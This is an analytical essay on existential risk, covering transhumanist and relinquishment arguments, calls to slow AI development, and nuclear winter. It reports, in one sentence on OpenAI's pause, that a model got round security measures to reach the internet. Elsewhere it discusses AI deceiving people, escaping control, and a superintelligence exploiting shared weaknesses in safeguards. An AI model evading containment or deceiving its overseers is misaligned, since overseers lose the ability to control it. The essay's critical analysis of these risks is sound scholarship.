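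Verdoux also reasons by elimination, which works only if the list of options is complete. The three alternatives do not include a temporary moratorium on a single technology, or Bostrom's policy of speeding up defences and slowing down weapons. In a note, Verdoux says that the world will not become safer even with Bostrom's policy. That may be true, but Verdoux needed to show that the policy is more dangerous than the transhumanist programme, which Verdoux also expects to make the world less safe. The programme is therefore "the safest unsafe passage into the future" only among the options Verdoux considers.

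### Walker's bet on better people

Transhumanists would develop the same world-changing technologies that Fukuyama would allow, and would also enhance people, so their programme carries the dangers of his policy as well as those of enhancement. Leaving aside the worry about underground experiments, it can be safer only if enhanced people reduce the risk of extinction by more than the attempt to create them adds. Suppose that a future without enhancement carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction, and that the attempt to create posthumans carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. Posthumans would then have to reduce the 30 per cent risk to below about 22 per cent for the attempt to make extinction less likely overall.

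In his essay "Ship of Fools", Walker admits that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment, but argues that "it is even more dangerous not to attempt it", because a future with only humans in it will probably end in extinction. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes the passage. The essay appeared in the online magazine *The Global Spiral* in February 2009, as one of ten contributions that Metanexus' *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"* presents as a response to transhumanism's critics.

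Walker compared three options. If things continue as they are, more and more people will be able to do enormous harm, particularly with biotechnology. Giving up the knowledge and tools would take draconian measures that he found implausible. The remaining option is to create posthumans. Walker thought that fears about the misuse of technology are really fears about stupidity and viciousness, so the best leaders for a dangerous period would be the brightest and most virtuous beings available. He also thought the downside was limited, because humans will soon be able to destroy civilisation anyway and posthumans probably won't have a much greater capacity for evil than that.

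The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a sharp reply. It suggested that Walker's case may be a tautology, since if transhumanists succeed in making wiser and better beings, those beings will of course behave more wisely and better. The charge is a little unfair, because Walker also argued that if transhumanists fail, things could hardly get worse. The journal doubted this too, since advances in neuroscience may create new ways to inflict pain and degradation.

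Walker's claim about the downside has a further weakness, even if only extinction matters. Nobody can do worse than kill everyone, but a vicious posthuman might be much more likely to do so if it could defeat defences that stop human attackers.

According to the reply, humans might also be unable to recognise posthuman virtue, just as a cat on a diet does not understand that its owner is doing it a favour. The transition might replace human civilisation instead of saving it, though whether that would be a loss depends on what counts as survival.

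A reader who commented beneath the reply made the more practical objection that Walker feared a malicious amateur would release an engineered virus, but did not explain how posthumans would prevent this. The reader also pointed out that the wisest and most intelligent people don't run the world today, and asked why they would if technology had made them that way. This challenges Walker's central argument, because if a handful of malicious people can kill everyone, safety depends on the worst people with access to the technology, who would still be a threat even if other people were made better.

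### The proactionary principle

Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism, starts from the benefits of technology and does not need to show that every alternative is more dangerous. His *The Proactionary Principle* sets out a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology, based largely on discussions at a 2004 summit of his organisation, the Extropy Institute. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form. A strong version of that principle from 1999 calls for protective measures against a threatened harm even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the person proposing the activity.

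More objected that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst about a new technology and wrongly assume that banning it will hurt nobody. Richer countries tend to have healthier citizens, so rules that slow economic growth may shorten lives, and a rule against genetically modified crops may leave people hungry. These harms are easy to miss because nobody can identify the people an uninvented drug would have cured. Econlib (2007) says this argument shows an appreciation of opportunity cost, the economists' term for what people give up by choosing one thing over another.

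Under More's principle, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a restriction. Decision makers should rely on science instead of popular fears, treat natural and technological risks alike, and estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology. They should consider a restriction only when a harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and any restriction should be proportionate to the danger. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* adds a trigger for reconsidering the decision once conditions may have changed.

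More's principle is sensible for ordinary hazards, and much of it would improve any system of regulation. Its implications for extinction are less clear. He gives known threats precedence over hypothetical ones, immediate over distant, and more certain over less certain. Extinction by a technology that does not yet exist would come last on all three counts. However, he also gives priority to human life and to irreversible harms, which would put extinction first. He would give less weight to a harm if people could adapt to it, but nobody can adapt to extinction. The principle contains no rule for settling this conflict, so two people could apply it in good faith to the same technology and reach opposite answers.

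More's preferred remedies are learning by acting and the common-law approach of making people pay for the injuries they cause. Both are also poorly suited to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn or to sue.

### More and Wood on artificial intelligence

More applied this outlook to artificial intelligence in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The futurist David Wood (2023) raised three objections to the essay in *The rise of AI*, and More replied in the comments a few days later.

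The most instructive of the three is about arithmetic. More had quoted a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions that must all hold before artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The system must have real intelligence, pursue goals as an agent, be able to act in the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying eight probabilities easily produces a small number, about 0.4 per cent if each is 50 per cent.

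The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met rises to 43 per cent. Simple multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent, which these are not. A system that improves itself and has an alien morality is probably also more likely to deceive people and escape their control.

Wood objected that a catastrophe does not need all eight conditions. Developers might misconfigure a system, criminals might hack it, or several systems might interact in ways nobody foresaw. He therefore wanted to add probabilities instead of multiplying them. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance, would give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster. But Wood also expected a catastrophe to require at least two things to go wrong together, so a sound estimate would multiply the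 probabilities of the conditions along each route and then combine the routes.

More conceded most of this point. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and that he had presented his list as obstacles to one scenario, in which artificial intelligence itself destroys humanity. He agreed that Wood's approach made a lot of sense for the full range of dangers.

Wood also accused More of leaving out careful development and offering only a choice between stopping advanced artificial intelligence and rushing towards it. More rejected this description. His essay had proposed measures such as legal liability, product recalls and insurance, which would slow development compared with doing nothing.

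Wood and More still disagreed about government. Wood thought regulators should tolerate some local harm, because people can learn from their mistakes, but be much stricter about global ruin, which allows no such learning. More answered that real agencies rarely behave as their designers hope, because officials respond to their own incentives and companies often gain influence over the agencies meant to control them. He cited American nuclear regulation as a classic example of harmful rules.

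Wood's distinction is the right one to apply to extinction, and More's liability rules are no substitute for preventing ruin. But More's warning applies to whoever is responsible for prevention, and Wood did not show how to build an agency that avoids the usual failures. He asked for a study of where regulation had worked or gone wrong in other industries, which would provide the evidence needed in this dispute.

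More has since put the opportunity argument more starkly. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that at an online debate in January 2026 he stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age, and that such a system could help to prevent what the magazine calls the "extinction" of every living person. This stretches the word, because if everyone now alive dies of old age, their descendants can carry on, whereas extinction leaves none. The argument is therefore strongest for people who care mainly about those already living. Bostrom has recently moved in a similar direction. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that he now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

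### Accelerationism and its defensive variant

Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that spread online from 2022, want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. They generally trust markets and competition to deal with the harms. The American investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto expressing similar views in 2023. Some accelerationists would accept machines as humanity's successors, so they also disagree with critics about what deserves to survive.

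Neither Verdoux nor More provides enough support for going as fast as possible. Verdoux regarded the transhumanist programme as the least bad of several dangerous choices, and More wants restrictions that match the danger. Accelerationists need to show either that speed itself makes people safer or that its benefits always outweigh the added risk. Competition is a weak basis for the first claim because markets supply too little protection against extinction.

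Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a middle course called defensive accelerationism. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better vaccines and more secure software. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin emphasises speeding up defences more than delaying weapons. He also distrusts concentrated power, so he wants protection that does not depend on a world government or universal surveillance.

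This approach is most convincing where defensive tools are clearly distinct from offensive ones. An air filter that removes viruses from a school is no use to someone who wants to spread them. But software that finds security flaws can help a defender repair a system or an attacker break into it. Developing such software faster helps only if defenders get it first or can act on its findings sooner than attackers.

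Several speakers at the January 2026 debate favoured such defences. Participants discussed a "technological immune system", with vaccines against biological threats and automated "lawyer bots" against those from artificial intelligence. More and others opposed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who once championed superintelligence and now expects it to kill everyone if developers build it with today's methods. He argues that nobody can inspect the inner workings of current systems well enough to know why they act as they do, or be confident of giving a superintelligence safe goals as a result.

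The Mindplex writer, a self-declared hardline supporter of artificial intelligence, replied that people are opaque to one another too and manage to live together. But humans have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, which limits what any of them can do to the rest, and a superintelligence might not face those limits.

Yudkowsky's opponents rely on several safeguards, none of which they claim would be perfect. This is known as the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes, but a stack of slices may have no hole running all the way through. If three independent safeguards each miss one threat in ten, only one threat in a thousand gets past all three. This calculation works well for accidents, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence with hostile goals, which could search for a weakness that all three safeguards share.

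## The case for giving up or slowing dangerous technology

Some people want to stop or slow a technology because it may kill everyone. Others object to human enhancement because they expect it to turn humans into something else or split them into unequal groups. A person can hold either view without the other. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence and would rather enhance human minds, while a bioethicist who opposes genetically engineering children may have no opinion about AI.

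### Joy's argument for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. He was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he insisted that he was not a Luddite.

His main worry was that an engineered virus or a self-copying robot, unlike a bomb, can multiply, so a laboratory accident could grow into a worldwide disaster. He also thought that far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which would give small groups and even individuals a power that only states had possessed. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".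 Governments had developed the older weapons mostly in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had no financial incentive to publicise the dangers.

Joy settled on relinquishment, or giving up dangerous technologies, after rejecting the two alternatives he considered, which were colonising space and building defences. He thought that colonising space would leave most people behind and that the colonists might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would work like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat.

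Joy's argument directly challenges Bostrom's policy of developing defences first, but is only partly convincing. A worldwide swarm of defensive robots might well be as frightening as the robots it was meant to destroy. But vaccines and air filters are not as frightening as the threats they protect against, and Joy gave no reason to treat all defences alike.

Joy's forecasts have had mixed results. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers quite likely within twenty years, and it has not come. He also expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, which looks much more plausible now than it did in 2000. He argued that the dangerous new technologies would not need large facilities or rare materials, but companies train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors could find and count. His warning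 that ideas "can't be put back in a box" applies better after training, when the finished model is a file that a thief could copy.

### The replies, and some cases of restraint

Several transhumanists answered Joy within months. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More called relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored earlier work on the same dangers. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable, so people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

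The main replies, which Bostrom collected in the FAQ, are that a worldwide ban has no realistic prospect of success, would delay protective uses of the technology, and would weaken those who obey it relative to less scrupulous groups. The FAQ adds that the poorest people may accept more risk than the rich for a chance to improve their lives. However, Bostrom allowed for bans that governments can verify, and noted that better surveillance or a change in international relations might make a ban enforceable later.

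These claims about what happens when people hold back can be tested against past cases. Joy's favourite example was biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. Joy explained that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries.

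The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the Russian government did not admit the cause until 1992. Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

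This history supports the claim that bans are hard to enforce, but it gives less support to the other two replies. The convention permits work on vaccines and other peaceful research, so it was unlikely to delay defences. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so Soviet cheating did not leave it helpless. The American decision made sense even if other countries cheated, because enemies cannot steal the design for a cheap weapon if nobody has invented it.

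Biologists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, those colleagues complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. They later relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than they had feared.

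Asilomar is good evidence that a temporary moratorium on specific experiments can work, an option missing from Verdoux's list of alternatives. But the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public money, and the pause lasted only months. The scientists wanted to resume the work safely and never proposed giving it up.

In December 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life, asked colleagues not to create it. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The group did not object to research on single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, so the ban they want would do little to hold back medicine. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism, so scientists have had little temptation to ignore the request.

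Restraint seems to last best when the forbidden thing has little commercial value and is easy to tell apart from permitted work. Joy wrote that verification becomes harder as banned activities come to resemble legitimate ones, and that his three technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. He therefore thought restraint would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, along with a code of conduct for scientists and the courage to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. His proposal would be much more intrusive than the convention he admired, and the convention's history suggests that governments would be reluctant to accept it.

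### Calls to halt or slow artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is now the main subject of this debate. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence. Countries would monitor the chips this work requires and, as a last resort, use force against a country that continued it. The proposal to use force is close to Bostrom's case for a pre-emptive strike against dangerous nanotechnology, and a government would face the same difficulty of acting on a prediction.

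In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made current AI systems possible. Their demand is milder than Joy's because it covers only one technology and sets conditions for resuming work on it.

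In 2026 similar calls came from inside the industry, though most asked for a slower pace rather than a halt. Employees of the leading companies called for a slowdown that summer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down on 12 September. He argued that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with what the systems can do.

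Amodei published a more detailed proposal on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out the five rules he wants in American law:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
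- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve future ones.
- The government could block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period addresses the fear that artificial intelligence will begin to improve itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic plans to try a shorter, 14-day version and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that the postponement is substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival three months behind would catch up after about two six-week delays.

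This is a concrete example of the FAQ's point about weakening those who comply. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each threshold. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they also want common standards, so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got round security measures to reach the internet, and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would remove much of that disadvantage among American companies, but not against foreign ones.

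Foreign competition is the US government's main reason for refusing to slow AI development. Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026) reports that President Trump has largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Trump has also warned that strict rules could let China catch up. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once an administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as dangerous in itself. On 29 September Trump and leading technology executives agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits. Amodei welcomed the agreement but argued that one company breaking its promise would be enough to endanger the public.

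The politics of AI regulation may be changing. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that Trump still preferred voluntary safeguards in early December. It also cites a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly. According to the Business Times, Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go well beyond Amodei's rules by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence.

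To answer the argument about China, Amodei proposes blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers and cutting off their remote access to data centres. He thinks a longer American lead would give companies room to be careful. This is a reasonable way to gain time if the controls work and the companies use the lead to improve safety. It would be less useful for a long halt, because a lead eventually runs out, and a country may be less willing to sign a treaty if its rival is deliberately holding it back. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement on a slowdown could be even harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination at the United Nations but said the situation required practical solutions.

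Others doubt that careful development would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Amodei asserts but doesn't really defend the claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. thezvi adds that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing itself, and considers even Anthropic's best safety standards "woefully inadequate". The disagreement is partly about whether evaluators can recognise when a system has become too dangerous for its safeguards, as Amodei's rules assume. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody understands these systems well enough to do so, a dangerous model could pass every test, and only a halt would help.

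More's point that delay also causes deaths is a serious objection to an indefinite ban. It is a much weaker objection to a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow a great deal of testing. Kurzweil's claim that development is inevitable looks weaker than it did in 2000, now that two of the leading companies have postponed or paused training. But neither company intends to stop permanently or has shown that it would keep waiting if a rival overtook it.

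### A treaty to preserve the human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) wanted to ban a form of enhancement even if it worked as intended. They drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which would require every country to prohibit pregnancies from cloned embryos or from embryos with intentional inheritable changes. They also wanted both acts to become international crimes.

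Annas and colleagues opposed human cloning partly on safety grounds. Most attempts to clone animals had failed, and many of the clones that survived to birth were sick, so the group considered an attempt on humans to be unethical experimentation. Their most unusual argument was about what would happen if cloning worked. They expected it to lead to attempts at making "better" children, and eventually to a new species. These posthumans might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, or ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. Annas and colleagues concluded that this "predictable potential for genocide" made such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

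They also argued on democratic grounds that, because altering the species affects everyone, no scientist, company or single country has the right to decide on it, and only a body representing the whole world should do so. They allowed that cloning might be justified in an emergency, such as a catastrophe that left every human sterile, but they foresaw no such need.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replied that enhancement would probably produce a continuous range of abilities that overlapped with those of unenhanced people, rather than two separate species. It also pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent. They do not do so, because laws and institutions protect people whose abilities are unequal.

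The point about a continuous range is good, but it depends on access. If only rich families could afford the changes and they mostly married one another, the range might develop a gap. The comparison with height is less reassuring, because tall people do not live apart from short people or control better weapons. In the history of colonial conquest, groups with such advantages often enslaved or killed those without them. Bostrom is right that institutions can restrain the strong, but it matters whether both groups live under the same ones.

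Bostrom accepted that discrimination for or against modified people could become a serious problem. He treated separately the case of a single being or small group that becomes powerful enough to take over the planet, and wrote that whoever creates such a being must make sure it is humane. This case seems more likely to arise from superintelligence than from engineered embryos, which take decades to grow up. In the FAQ he estimated that inheritable enhancement would need at least forty or fifty years to have much effect, and that faster methods would probably have overtaken it by then. If so, the treaty would restrict the slowest route to posthumanity and leave the others open.

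Even a narrower treaty, a ban on human cloning, failed at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed it, but countries disagreed about whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. On 6 November 2003, the legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The General Assembly eventually adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

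National laws have done more. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts over 50 countries whose laws or regulations restrict inheritable changes, 29 of which have ratified a binding treaty, the Oviedo Convention. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. China's guidelines prohibited the experiment but were not binding. Scientists around the world condemned him, so the norm against such experiments evidently had wide support, though it did not stop him.

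### Human nature and equal dignity

Francis Fukuyama objects to enhancement because he fears that, even without a war between species, it would threaten the belief that all people are equal. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Fukuyama writes that something unique about the human race entitles all its members to a higher moral status than the rest of nature, and that denying this would lead down "a very perilous path". He calls the essential human quality "Factor X". If technology altered it, some people might claim more rights than others, and infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements might lose the protection they have now.

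Bostrom answered that one group can gain moral status without another losing it. Western societies have extended full status to women, to men without property and to people who are not white, and they could extend it to posthumans. But this does not fully answer Fukuyama's worry, which is about why people have equal rights. If people have rights because they can think and choose, then beings who think and choose far better might seem to deserve more.

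A better answer is that basic rights can depend on reaching a threshold. Adults differ greatly in intelligence, yet democracies do not give the most intelligent citizens extra votes. Posthumans could likewise far exceed the threshold without gaining additional basic rights. That would settle the philosophical question, but posthumans would still have to accept the principle when they had the power to ignore it.

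Leon Kass, another critic of enhancement, feared that mastery of human nature would make people shallow and contented, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that Huxley's characters are not posthuman, since their rulers deliberately stunt most of them, and that the best protection is to let individuals and parents choose for themselves. Freedom of choice guards against a government like Huxley's, but it works less well against competition, where parents may pay for an enhancement only because other parents have. The FAQ recognises this problem and says people should put less emphasis on enhancements such as extra height, which help one child only by putting others at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain who would ensure this.

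### The ideologies behind general artificial intelligence

In their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the race to build general artificial intelligence descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (More's version of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the movement to build general AI. They argue that this movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it avoid accountability. Gebru's institute also studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, on whom the industry depends, according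 to TIME.

Bostrom, a transhumanist, answered the charge of eugenics by condemning the coercive state programmes of the last century. He wanted parents to make their own reproductive decisions, with the state stepping in only to prevent serious harm to a child. His proposals therefore differ from forced sterilisation, but free choices could still be unfair, since many parents choosing alike could reinforce a prejudice against disabled people.

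The history is weaker as an explanation for the race to build general artificial intelligence. A goal with bad origins can still be worth pursuing, and companies and governments have other reasons to want the technology, including profit and rivalry with China. Critics who reject every belief in the bundle could still think those reasons are enough to explain what the companies do.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice, which does not depend on the history, is to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety protocols for a system when they know what it is supposed to do. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays against known diagnoses, but no list of tests covers a system meant to do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop general systems for a different reason, but much of the work they would allow is the kind that Gebru and Torres recommend. A program with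 a defined task can still be dangerous, though. One that only designs viruses is the kind of tool Joy feared.

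## Could war or advanced technology kill everyone?

People who want to halt a dangerous technology and people who want to get through the dangerous period quickly both assume that something could kill everyone. Killing everyone would be much harder than killing most people. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach submarine crews, Antarctic research stations and villages on remote islands, or leave the last survivors unable to feed themselves and raise children.

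Some people could also survive but never recover from the collapse of civilization. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes this outcome as well as extinction. Nobody can infer from the number of dead whether a collapse would be permanent, because recovery depends on what the survivors know, what fuel and metal they can reach, and how long their descendants have to rebuild.

### Nuclear war

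Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine countries held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for possible use. Armed forces had deployed about 4,000 of these with missiles and aircraft and kept more than 2,000 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. If these warheads were used in a war, the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people but would leave most of the world's land untouched.

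Russell and Einstein feared that fallout would kill the people who survived the explosions. Fallout would kill many people downwind, but its radiation weakens quickly. By a common rule of thumb, it falls to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. The argument that nuclear war could cause extinction now rests mainly on nuclear winter, in which burning cities lead to famine far from any explosion.

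In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists quantified this chain by modelling six week-long wars, each producing between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. The five smaller wars were between India and Pakistan. In the largest, between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 warheads struck targets in seven countries, including China. The team used a climate model to estimate how the soot would change temperature, sunlight and rain, a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food.

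| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column is for a scenario in which each country keeps as many people as possible alive on a minimum diet and gives them half its animal feed. In the largest war, the air over cropland cools by up to 14.8°C. During the last ice age, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler than now. Three to four years after the war, crops supply around 90 per cent fewer calories.

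The model used the 2010 population of the countries it covered, 6.7 billion. If the bombs and the famine killed everyone in the bottom row, about a billion people would remain. That count stops before the worst harvests, so more would probably die later. The model also left out contaminated soil, stronger ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. It also left out hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and microbial protein, which could ease it. Australia did much better than most countries because wheat, which supplies nearly half its calories, grew well in the model despite the cold. New Zealand also suffered less than most. Both would probably receive many refugees.

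The early links in the chain are also uncertain. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies study requested by Congress, found especially large uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and societies would respond. The study reviewed existing research but did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its scope.

The effect of smoke from burning cities on the climate depends mostly on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Whether it gets that high depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm with a strong rising column of hot air. The cities that burned in the Second World War may be poor guides, because builders now use different materials.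 A blast can also put out flames, or leave smouldering rubble that starts new fires.

The National Academies committee proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a large war, less than half the number in the bottom row of the table. It also thought countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. Half of the American and Russian stockpiles would be roughly 4,000 warheads, so the number in the table is not absurd, but a war that large would require many weapons that are now in storage.

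Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether nuclear war would severely cool the planet. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split between researchers at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly doubt it. Both groups largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a country that would starve after its own successful attack has little reason to plan one. That interest may explain why some scientists stress the doubts, but it does not show that the doubts are wrong. A United Nations panel is expected to publish an assessment in 2027.

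This dispute could change the expected death toll by billions, but it matters less to the risk of extinction, because even the scientists who expect severe cooling expect survivors. The step from famine to extinction is the least well supported part of the argument, since people in every refuge would have to run out of stored food and be unable to grow or catch enough to survive.

Bostrom still kept nuclear war on his 2002 list of existential risks, though he excluded a war between India and Pakistan. He argued that an existential risk exists as long as nobody can be sure that anyone would survive, that the climatic effects were poorly known, and that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did. He added that survivors living in Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than other animals. The first argument sets a very low standard for what counts as an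 existential risk, since people can rarely be sure how a disaster that has never happened would turn out.

His point about future arsenals has become more relevant. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date. They did not announce talks on cutting arsenals. China rejects such talks because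 it has far fewer weapons than the other two, about 620 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate.

The world now has less than a fifth of the roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads it had in the mid-1980s. Governments would need many years to return to that level, and other countries would probably notice.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

A billion survivors, or even a few million, would start with advantages the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, printed books, and refined metal in ruined cities. They would also know that engines, vaccines and radios are possible, which would spare them much fruitless searching.

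The survivors' main disadvantage would be the shortage of easily reached coal and oil that worried Bostrom. They could burn charcoal and build water wheels, but nobody knows whether a society could rebuild modern industry from there without cheap coal. Specialised knowledge might disappear too, since a chip factory or a drug company depends on thousands of suppliers. The National Academies committee warned that failures could spread between food, finance, communications and other systems that depend on one another.

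Recovery could also be very slow but still possible. People went from the first farms to steam engines in about 10,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. A dark age of 10,000 years would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but it would last only 1 per cent of that time. A collapse would be permanent only if every later generation also failed to recover, and no one has shown why that must happen.

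History provides only weak evidence about whether survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of its people, but most of its farms and tools remained and the survivors could still trade. No society has had to rebuild industry without outside help.

### Engineered disease

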